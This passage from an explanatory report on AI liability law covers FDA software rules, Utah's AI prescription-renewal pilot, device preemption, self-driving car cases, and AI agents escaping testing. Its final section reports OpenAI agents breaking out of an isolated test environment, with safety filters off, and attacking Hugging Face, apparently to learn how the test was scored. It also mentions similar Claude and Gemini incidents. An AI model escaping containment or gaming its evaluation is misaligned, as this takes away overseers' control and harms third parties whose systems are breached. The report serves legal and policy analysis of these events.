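Congress separately excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA applies a similar policy to low-risk wellness products, and it widened that policy on the same day in January. It had earlier warned the company WHOOP that a wristband for estimating blood pressure could not be a wellness product, because blood pressure is inherently tied to diagnosing disease. The wider policy allows a non-invasive sensor to estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen or blood glucose for wellness purposes if its maker avoids medical claims and the outputs do not guide treatment.

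Such a product is allowed to tell users that seeing a health professional might help, but not to call a reading abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse users, who will learn that they should see a doctor but not why.

### Three invented products

The first product helps hospital pharmacists choose antibiotics. It reads a patient's age, allergies and latest kidney test, then lists three suitable drugs with the guideline behind each. It uses ordinary medical information and no images or signals. Pharmacists count as health professionals, and they have several options and time to read the guidelines. The program meets all four criteria, so it is not a device. If it named only one drug because nothing else was suitable, the FDA would probably not enforce the device rules against it. If it also analysed chest X-rays, it would be a device.

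Suppose a company sells a wristband that estimates blood pressure overnight and plots it against sleep. The decision support exclusion cannot apply, because the wristband reads a sensor and informs its wearer rather than a clinician. But it can be a wellness product if the company has validated the numbers and makes no medical claims. An update then adds a message saying that the wearer's pressure is too high and that it is time to ask about tablets. The wristband is now a device, even though its sensor and numbers haven't changed, because the message describes the reading as abnormal and points towards treatment.

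The last product is a chat service for people with an underactive thyroid. It asks about symptoms, looks up the latest blood test, changes the dose and sends a prescription to the pharmacy. Its inputs alone would not make it a device, but federal law treats it as one because it deals directly with patients and no professional reviews its decisions. Under state law, changing a prescription also counts as practising medicine, which the service is not licensed to do. The company would need FDA permission and a change in state law if both regulators enforced their rules, but could start immediately without either if each regulator left the service to the other.

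### Utah lets software renew prescriptions

In January 2026, Utah launched a pilot similar to the thyroid service, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. A patient proves their identity, photographs the old label or bottle, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illnesses. The system checks a national pharmacy database and can then order another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances, and it passes difficult cases to a doctor.

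#### What Utah waived

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The state's licensing division agreed not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI authorises a prescription renewal, and relaxed some telehealth rules. It also agreed not to discipline a clinician who serves only as the named prescriber and relies on the AI without dealing with the patient. A wrong renewal can therefore carry the name of a clinician who faces no professional penalty for it.

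Injured patients keep every legal remedy they had before the waiver, including private lawsuits. Doctronic must protect the state's AI office and licensing division from the cost of claims. The company must also have adequate financial resources, but the agreement does not require insurance. Politico reported in January 2026 that Doctronic had obtained malpractice insurance covering the AI system.

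#### Who supervises

A doctor must approve each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards, and from then on they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Doctronic's founders described a lighter second phase, with checks on only 10% of cases, in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Doctronic must log the system's decisions, send the AI office monthly reports, and tell the office when the company learns that a renewal caused harm. Pharmacists can send a renewal back to a Doctronic doctor, but it is unclear how a pharmacist's own legal responsibility applies when AI made the decision, a question the law firm Quarles raises in *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*.

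The medical licensing board has no formal role in the pilot. Its chair, Alan Smith, learned of the pilot from the news, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). A separate five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the pilot. In April, 11 of the licensing board's 14 members asked the state to suspend it. The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), and the two sides have since formed a joint working group.

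Smith worries mainly that patients' health can change. The list of drugs includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if someone develops a stomach ulcer. A doctor who sees the patient might notice, whereas the AI depends largely on what the patient tells it. In May, the AI office considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to require access to patients' health records. Some drugs have since come off the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

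#### Results so far

Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two approved in 97% of cases. The AI declined to renew in the other 28%, and reviewers thought it had been too cautious in 31% of those they examined.

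The 97% figure favours the AI, because second doctors looked only at cases where the first had hesitated, and they might have objected to some renewals that the first approved. Even if we take the figure at face value, a system that handled 100,000 requests at these rates would renew 72,000 prescriptions, including more than 2,000 that neither doctor would have approved on the information the system had gathered. Most of those 2,000 might do no harm, but the figures do not include the natural comparison, which is ordinary refills by busy doctors. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review.

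After about three months, the AI office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page listed no reports of serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit yet. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit. During this period, a doctor had to authorise every renewal, so these findings are of little help in predicting what will happen when the AI works alone.

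#### The FDA's position

The senator who sponsored Utah's law described the principle as "doctor, not device" in the state's announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. Doctronic also regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the system meets the definition of a device in FDA guidance. The argument is strong because the AI advises patients directly and then acts on its own conclusions. Utah's agreement leaves federal law in force and makes Doctronic responsible for obtaining any federal permits it needs.

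Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA for permission. An FDA spokesperson said only that the agency had authorised no AI chatbots and wanted to encourage innovation while keeping patients safe. The AI avoids device regulation because it is called a doctor, but the waiver also exempts it from oversight by the regulator of doctors. If the FDA continues to stay out, Utah's AI office will be the only public body that checks the system.

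The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. The agreement was signed in October 2025 and lasts twelve months, with one possible extension of up to a year, so the pilot can continue in December 2026 only if the agreement has been extended.

Texas and Wyoming have also begun to waive rules for AI, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed formal licences for AI medical services. In Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would let AI prescribe drugs if both the state and the FDA authorised it. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

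### Could the FDA examine software like a doctor?

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a way of regulating generative AI that borrows from how doctors are trained and licensed. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) summarises the discussion paper. The agency would sort AI functions by how serious a wrong output could be and how independently they act, from offering information to acting without supervision. The AI would first take standardised tests of clinical knowledge and safety. It might then be tested on actors playing patients, or run silently alongside real doctors so that researchers could compare its decisions with theirs. After approval it would be re-examined periodically.

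The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has endorsed this approach for other devices but has been reluctant to use it in practice. It matters who does the monitoring, because a model's performance can drift without anyone changing the product.

*Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* does not commit the FDA to anything, and the agency's page for the paper explains that it does not address whether the ideas fit the FDA's existing legal powers. Some lawyers doubt that the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. The agency received hundreds of comments, Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* Groups representing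 doctors and hospitals want the FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance because, they argue, developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools, according to Vaidya (2026) in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*.

### How the label affects compensation

FDA approval can protect a company from lawsuits by patients its device injures. Federal law forbids states from imposing safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, and courts treat many lawsuits under state law as such requirements. Lawyers call this override of state law preemption.

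In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in a patient's artery during heart treatment. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, its most thorough review. The US Supreme Court held that the approval barred the patient's negligence and strict liability claims, because a jury that found the design unsafe would be overruling the FDA. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's requirements and state law gives them a matching claim.

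The Court reached the opposite result in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), allowing a lawsuit over a failed pacemaker wire. The FDA had only "cleared" the wire, which meant finding it substantially equivalent to a product already on sale. The Court allowed the lawsuit because this process had not set safety requirements for the wire. It noted that clearance took the agency about 20 hours on average, compared with 1,200 for full approval.

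Most AI devices reach the market through clearance, so their makers usually lack the protection that Medtronic had in *Riegel*. But an AI system that treats patients on its own might be risky enough to need full approval. A patient could then lose the right to sue over a decision for which they could have sued a human doctor. Anyone who wants the FDA to examine AI the way doctors are examined has to consider this, since doctors remain liable for malpractice after they pass their exams.

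A second rule, the "learned intermediary" rule, protects makers that work through doctors. The maker of a prescription drug or device usually fulfils its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who decides what to tell the patient. The rule assumes that a doctor weighs the risks for each patient. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a man caught polio from a vaccine he received at a mass immunisation clinic, where no doctor had done this. A federal appeals court held that the manufacturer had to make sure that warnings reached the people taking the vaccine. A company whose AI renews prescriptions without a doctor is in a similar position and would probably have to warn patients itself.

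The software's status changes all three duties:

| Status of the software | Who checks it before use | Who must report an injury | The maker's best defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device with full approval | FDA, thoroughly | Maker and hospital | *Riegel* bars most claims |
| Cleared device | FDA, mainly for similarity to older devices | Maker and hospital | It warned the doctor |
| Decision support that is not a device | No regulator | Nobody, under device law | The doctor could review its reasoning |
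| Utah's renewal system | Utah's AI office | Doctronic, to the AI office | No court has decided |

Suppose, as Smith fears, the Utah system renews a blood thinner for a woman who has developed an ulcer. She bleeds badly and sues Doctronic. The company can't invoke *Riegel*, because the FDA hasn't approved the system. She could argue, as the patient did in *Brown v. Shyne*, that anyone who takes on a doctor's work must show a doctor's skill. Utah's agreement supports her argument, because it holds the AI to most of the rules for telehealth providers. She could also sue the named prescriber, because the state waived only its own power to discipline. But if she never mentioned her stomach pains, a jury might decide that a careful doctor would also have renewed the drug.

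Treating software as practising medicine can also reduce what an injured patient receives. Many states cap damages for pain and suffering in malpractice cases, and a company that persuades a court to treat it as a healthcare provider might benefit from the cap.

### Doctors caught between the software and the jury

When a doctor uses AI, the patient's most obvious claim is for malpractice, whether the doctor followed bad advice or ignored good advice. The decision support exclusion makes the doctor an even more obvious defendant, because its fourth criterion requires that a professional be able to check the software's reasoning.

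Few such cases have reached juries, so researchers have tested how jurors might react. Michael Bernstein and colleagues, in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (NEJM AI, 2025), asked American adults to judge an imaginary radiologist who had missed something on a scan. One group of 652 read about a brain bleed and another of 682 about cancer. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, what the AI had found, and whether participants learned its error rate. This table shows the share who sided with the patient:

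| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34% | 56% |
| AI found it | 73% | 79% |
| AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 49% | 73% |

The radiologist missed the abnormality in every version. Participants were much harsher when the AI had caught it, but they were not clearly more lenient when the AI had also missed it than when there was no AI. Disclosing error rates helped the radiologist considerably in the brain bleed case, but the effect in the cancer case was too small to be statistically clear.

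An earlier experiment is slightly more reassuring for doctors. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer showed 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which a treatment harmed a patient. The AI recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants judged doctors more favourably for giving standard care and for following the AI. Accepting a recommendation of standard care was safer for the doctor than rejecting it, but rejecting a recommendation of unusual care and giving standard care brought no similar advantage.

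Participants in both studies judged short written stories without hearing opposing experts or deliberating with other jurors, so the percentages do not predict verdicts. But the results suggest that a doctor who disagrees with the AI takes a legal risk, at least if the AI turns out to be right. A radiologist who knows this may order a scan or a biopsy for every alarm, even when half are false. The exclusion for decision support depends on professionals using their own judgement, and fear of a lawsuit gives them a reason to defer to the software instead.

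### Device law in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent of the American exclusion for decision support. Software that gives doctors information for diagnosing or treating individual patients is normally a device, even if they can check its reasoning. It is usually in class IIa or higher, the second-lowest of four risk classes, so an independent certification body must review it before sale. The invented antibiotic program would therefore need a certificate in Austria, though it would not be regulated as a device in Ohio. If a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm, the software belongs in the highest class.

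The regulation also requires manufacturers to report and investigate serious incidents, take corrective action, and have enough financial cover for their potential liability, in proportion to the size of the company and the risk of the device. Utah's agreement is much vaguer about financial cover. Certification doesn't prevent a patient from suing over a defect, so European law has nothing like *Riegel*. Each member state still decides who may prescribe, so even a fully certified AI could sign prescriptions only if national law allowed it.

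## Who is the driver of a car that drives itself?

Like American medicine, American road law is split between the federal government and the states. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles, while states license drivers and fine them for driving badly. These two jobs seldom overlapped when people did the driving. NHTSA could order a recall for defective brakes, and a police officer could ticket a driver who ran a red light. With driving software, the two jobs overlap because the software is part of the vehicle but also makes driving decisions, such as whether to stop at a red light.

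Car makers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal standards for equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. No federal standard sets out how well software must drive, so NHTSA mostly acts after something has gone wrong. Some states require a permit first. In California, according to an analysis by the California Assembly, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must approve a driverless service if it finds that the manufacturer has done the testing needed to show the cars are safe.

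In 2016 NHTSA told Google that it would treat the company's self-driving system as the "driver" when applying federal standards to a car with no steering wheel. That helped engineers interpret the equipment rules, but it didn't identify a person whom police could ticket for a traffic violation.

### Levels of automation

SAE International, an engineering body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, a car can steer and control its speed at the same time, but the person behind the wheel must watch the road throughout and is still the driver. At Level 3, the system drives in some conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. The person may look away but must take over when an alert sounds. A Level 4 car, such as a robotaxi, needs nobody ready to take over as long as it stays within set limits, such as one city in good weather. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere, but none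 is on sale.

The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 matters most for deciding who is driving. The California Assembly's bill analysis *AB 1777* explains that California counts a vehicle as autonomous only from Level 3 upwards. The level depends on the job the manufacturer gives the human, not on how well the software drives. A company that tells customers to keep watching the road can therefore keep a very capable system at Level 2, with the customer as the driver, much as a wristband maker can avoid medical device law by not making medical claims. At Level 3, if an alert sounds and the car crashes two seconds later, the manufacturer and the person can each argue that the other was driving.

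### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, and an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

The NTSB reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. At 45 miles per hour, the car was about 370 feet away, several times the distance it needed to stop on a dry road. But the software never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. When it determined that a collision was imminent, it did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to leave emergencies to the operator. Vasquez was looking down at her phone until about a second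 before impact, and she began to steer only 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

According to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019), the board voted 3–0 that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It also found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators badly and done too little about "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The board's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber. Other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

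Uber and Vasquez were both responsible for preventing the crash. The NTSB was responsible for investigating it, but the agency cannot punish anyone or make other agencies follow its advice. It asked Arizona to require an application, including a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, before anyone tests self-driving cars on public roads. It also asked NHTSA to make companies submit a safety self-assessment. Uber paid Herzberg's husband and daughter a confidential settlement within two weeks of the crash.

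Uber's employee faced criminal charges, but the company did not. In March 2019 a prosecutor from another county found no basis for charging Uber. That prosecutor had taken the case because the local office had once worked with the company on a road safety campaign. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

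### Benavides v. Tesla

The next case involved an ordinary customer rather than a paid operator. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles per hour, past a stop sign and a flashing red light, and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

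Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so McGee was the driver and had to watch the road. He accepted some of the blame and settled with the victims separately. They also sued Tesla, arguing that Autopilot was defective and that the company had let people use it on roads it was not designed for. Tesla replied that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of speed, and that no car of that time would have prevented the crash.

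In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. The award works out as follows:

| Part of the award | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Victims' total losses | Set by the jury | $129m |
| McGee's share | 67% of $129m | $86.43m |
| Tesla's share | 33% of $129m | $42.57m |
| Punitive damages, against Tesla only | Set by the jury | $200m |
| **Tesla's total** | **$42.57m + $200m** | **$242.57m** |

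Florida makes each party pay only for its own share of the fault. Tesla therefore doesn't have to cover McGee's $86 million, and the victims can collect from McGee only what he agreed to pay in the settlement. More than four fifths of the award against Tesla is punitive damages, and the appeal especially concerns that part.

Florida law generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. If the limit is calculated from Tesla's own share of the compensatory damages, the punitive damages fall to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. If it is calculated from the full $129 million, the limit is $387 million and the jury's punitive award can stand. In July 2026, with the appeal still pending, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least apply the limit, according to 凤凰网科技's *Model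 S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese news report. They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. A Florida Senate bill to restrict the liability of companies that make driver assistance systems had stalled in committee in March.

The victims also had to do much of the investigating themselves. The Associated Press reported at the time of the verdict that Tesla had denied having key data from the car until a forensic expert working for the victims recovered it. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake. NHTSA acted on Autopilot only in December 2023, when Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers.

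Federal vehicle law makes lawsuits like this easier for plaintiffs than the medical device cases. It provides that meeting a federal safety standard does not exempt a manufacturer from liability under state common law, so car makers rarely have a defence as broad as Medtronic's in *Riegel*.

### What Cruise told the regulators

Vasquez and McGee both sat behind a steering wheel, but no one was in the robotaxi that ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. It belonged to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. A car with a human driver hit the woman first and threw her into the robotaxi's path, and then its driver fled. The robotaxi braked, but ran her over and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

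Cruise met officials the next day. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to review its own conduct, concluded that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. None of them told the officials. Cruise's staff planned to play the full video and let the officials see for themselves, but a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing it properly.

| Agency | What Cruise told it | What it did |
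|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Played a video on 3 October without mentioning the dragging. The two sides dispute how much of it the DMV saw | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi services | Described the crash without the dragging, and sent the full video about two weeks later | Settled for $112,500 |
| NHTSA | Played a video, then left the dragging out of its written crash reports | Opened a defect investigation and later imposed a $1.5 million penalty |
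| Federal prosecutors | Admitted in 2024 that a report to NHTSA was false | Agreed to defer prosecution in return for a $500,000 fine |

All three financial penalties against Cruise, about $2.1 million in total, were for omitting information, not for how its car drove. The driving error was treated as a product defect, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change what they do after a collision. General Motors reportedly paid the woman between $8 million and $12 million, and it closed the robotaxi business in December 2024.

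Several agencies had the power to investigate, but each relied on the company for the video and sensor data. With a human driver, the police can at least question someone at the scene who isn't a company representative.

### San Bruno's empty driver's seat

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, were looking for drunk drivers when a Waymo robotaxi made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They stopped it and found nobody inside. They could not issue a ticket, and joked afterwards that their citation books had no box for a robot. Instead they told the company about the mistake.

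The reason was that California required tickets for moving violations to go to a licensed driver, as a DMV spokesperson explains in Gadget Review's *California Cops Can Finally Ticket Driverless Cars*. The state therefore had no way to ticket Waymo when one of its driverless cars made an illegal turn. Parking tickets attach to the vehicle, so San Francisco had been able to give Waymo those for years. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) puts the fines at nearly $1 million since January 2025.

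Nobody was hurt, so there was nothing to compensate. If the car had hit a cyclist, the cyclist could have sued Waymo, and California requires companies that run self-driving cars to have at least $5 million of insurance or its equivalent. The gap was in preventing future harm. A human driver who collects enough violations can lose their licence, but the U-turn was not officially recorded against the software, which thousands of cars shared.

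#### The notice of noncompliance

California had already passed a remedy, Assembly Bill 1777, in 2024, but it took effect only on 1 July 2026. An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law may now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the procedure. The officer can tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming, and then leaves it in the car with the registration papers. The manufacturer must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer thought the car had put people at risk.

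The notice is not a fine, though a company that fails to pass one on can lose its permit. AB 1777 doesn't specify what happens to a company that receives a notice, as critics pointed out to Land Line, a magazine for truck drivers. Phil Ting, the bill's author, argued that with enough data the DMV could track safety better and adjust permits. That is a reasonable way to treat a fleet, since a limit on where it may drive could matter a lot to Waymo, which would barely notice a $200 fine. But this approach depends on the DMV using the data, because the law sets no number of violations at which the DMV has to act.

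For emergencies, the law also requires companies to staff a phone line that connects emergency crews to a remote operator within 30 seconds, and to direct their cars out of an area within two minutes of an official's order, according to Maxwell (2026) in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*.

#### The first five months

In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). A human driver would get a ticket for driving past a closure sign, but because software was driving, NHTSA's recall system handled the error as a defect in the car.

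The problem came back in the autumn, when three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). On 10 November a video showed another apparently trying to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The next day the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo noted that there were no injuries or collisions near Burlingame. Although the order covers only California, Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its other markets too, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The ban lasts until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

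So the DMV, which regulates drivers, stopped behaviour that a vehicle recall had failed to stop, and did so before anyone was injured. It is less clear that the new notices helped. The DMV gave the incidents as its reason, one of them had already spread widely on social media, and the agency had suspended Cruise in 2023 without any notices. The state's new rules made a clearer difference by letting the DMV restrict speeds, areas and operating conditions, so it could take Waymo off freeways and leave its city service running.

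A count of violations would also be a poor measure of safety unless it were divided by the miles driven. Kusano and colleagues, most of whom work for Waymo, found in 2025 that in 56.7 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. A fleet can drive into construction sites too often and still be safer overall than human drivers.

#### When a robotaxi gets stuck

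Another gap was that companies did not have to send anyone to the scene when a car crashed or blocked the road, according to Conklin (2026) in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, written for California's association of cities. Firefighters could be left to deal with the car. San Francisco had repeated trouble with Waymos that stalled or ran out of battery and needed towing, most famously on 4 July 2026, according to Pho (2026) in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*.

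California responded with another law, SB 1246. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) describes fines of up to $10,000 for operators whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, along with requirements for remote drivers and local support staff from 2028. Unlike AB 1777, SB 1246 sets a financial penalty for the harm. But the fine doesn't cover shorter blockages, which can still delay a fire engine considerably.

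### The moral crumple zone

Tempe is the best-known example of what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human in an automated system can similarly protect the technology by taking the blame for a failure they had little control over. One of her main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft. Accounts of the accident concentrated on the pilots' errors, although automation had helped wear down the skills they needed.

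Vasquez fits this description only partly. She could have braked, watching the road was most of her job, and nobody made her look at a phone. But Uber had switched off the car's emergency braking, had recently reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one, and did little to check whether the remaining person was paying attention. Its design relied on people to keep watching a machine that seldom fails, which they are bad at. The NTSB's findings assigned responsibility to both Vasquez and Uber, while the criminal law concentrated it on Vasquez. In that respect, Elish's idea describes the case well.

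In the Tesla case, McGee, the driver, bore 67% of the fault, but the company will pay most of the money if the verdict stands. McGee had more control than Elish's pilots did, so his share of the fault is not a clear sign of a crumple zone. In San Francisco and San Bruno, there was no human in the car to take the blame. Cruise was blamed in San Francisco, and no one was officially blamed in San Bruno.

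Removing the driver therefore removes one crumple zone but may create others. Robotaxi companies employ remote staff who advise cars when the software can't work out what to do. If one of them misses an alarm while helping several other cars and a crash follows, the company may be tempted to describe it as human error.

#### Who people blame in experiments

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people assign blame as Elish suggests. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues described crashes to participants in which each car had two drivers, one in control and the other able to step in. Either driver could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.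 Awad and colleagues worried that juries might therefore be too lenient with manufacturers when control is shared.

Niek Beckers and colleagues tested the idea more directly in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022). Their participants recognised that automation had made it harder for the driver to take over in time but still put most of the blame on the driver, which is very close to what Elish predicts.

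Other studies seem to show the opposite. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado compared automated cars with human drivers who made the same mistakes. People blamed the automated cars more, even in situations that were harder for a machine than for a person. Peng Liu and Yong Du found in 2022 that people judged a crash more harshly when automation caused it than when a human did.

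These results are compatible because the experiments asked different questions. People seem to judge a machine more strictly than a human when each drives alone, but when the two share a car and both fail, they blame the human more. This gives a manufacturer some reason to prefer Level 2 to Level 4, because a customer who must supervise the car can be blamed for a crash. The Miami verdict only partly fits this pattern. The jury blamed McGee twice as much as Tesla, but it also imposed $200 million in punitive damages on Tesla alone. The jurors had spent about three weeks hearing evidence on how Tesla designed and sold Autopilot, whereas participants in these studies read a few short paragraphs.

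### Federal and state rules in late 2026

State laws still give different answers to the question of who is driving. In Florida, the automated driving system counts as the operator while it is engaged, which is tidy on paper, but software can't pay a fine. Texas treats the system's owner as the operator for the purpose of traffic law, so its police have a company to cite. California has avoided the question by sending its notices to the manufacturer. (Britain and Germany have passed national laws that settle more of this in advance.)

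Federal equipment standards are still partly written for cars with human drivers. A company that wants to sell a car without a steering wheel may need an exemption, which normally covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. A 2021 order also requires companies to report certain crashes to NHTSA, and since June 2025 they have had five days to report the most serious ones. The California DMV now collects matching crash reports, along with each company's mileage, incidents in which a driverless car gets stuck, and police notices. California may therefore soon know much more than NHTSA about how these cars behave when they don't crash.

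Congress has been trying for years to write a general law. The House of Representatives passed one in 2017, but the Senate never voted on it. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House in February 2026, would make developers write a "safety case", a documented argument that their system is safe enough. It would also raise the exemption limit to 90,000 vehicles and restrict states' power to regulate how automated systems perform. Depending on how courts read that restriction, it might weaken orders like the one that took Waymo off the freeways.

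A narrower bill from July 2026, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, would set national standards to keep driverless cars out of the way of emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). Both bills face the same January 2027 deadline as the AI LEAD Act.

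## Which laws reach AI agents that escape from testing?

Most of the rules described so far apply to things that a company has put on the market or on the road. A robotaxi company, for example, needs a permit before its driverless cars can use California's roads, and the police know whom to call when one breaks the law. It is harder to say which rules apply to AI systems that were never supposed to leave a test environment, such as the agents that broke into other organisations' computers during testing in the summer of 2026.

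### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work and put the agents in an isolated computing environment with no internet access. Without being told to, the agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

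The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the California Attorney General's Office filed against OpenAI in November. Hugging Face noticed the attack and disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents were its own. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of them only when Hugging Face told it.

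Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a security test, apparently treating them as part of the exercise, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). OpenAI has told California's attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state alleges that the agents got into foreign government databases of health information, among other systems.

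The public knows much about the July attack, mostly because OpenAI chose to disclose it. The company and two independent research firms published their findings on 26 August, according to Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR's three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI could remove information from their report, though METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where the report noted it. By contrast, federal investigators did not need an invitation from Amazon when its drones hit a crane in Arizona, and they started work within a day.

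### Computer crime requires intent

A person who broke into Hugging Face to find out about a test would be committing a crime. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally gain access to a computer without authorisation. It has separate offences for damage that an intruder causes recklessly or by accident, but these also require intentional access. In Britain, an offender must intend to gain access and know that they have no permission.

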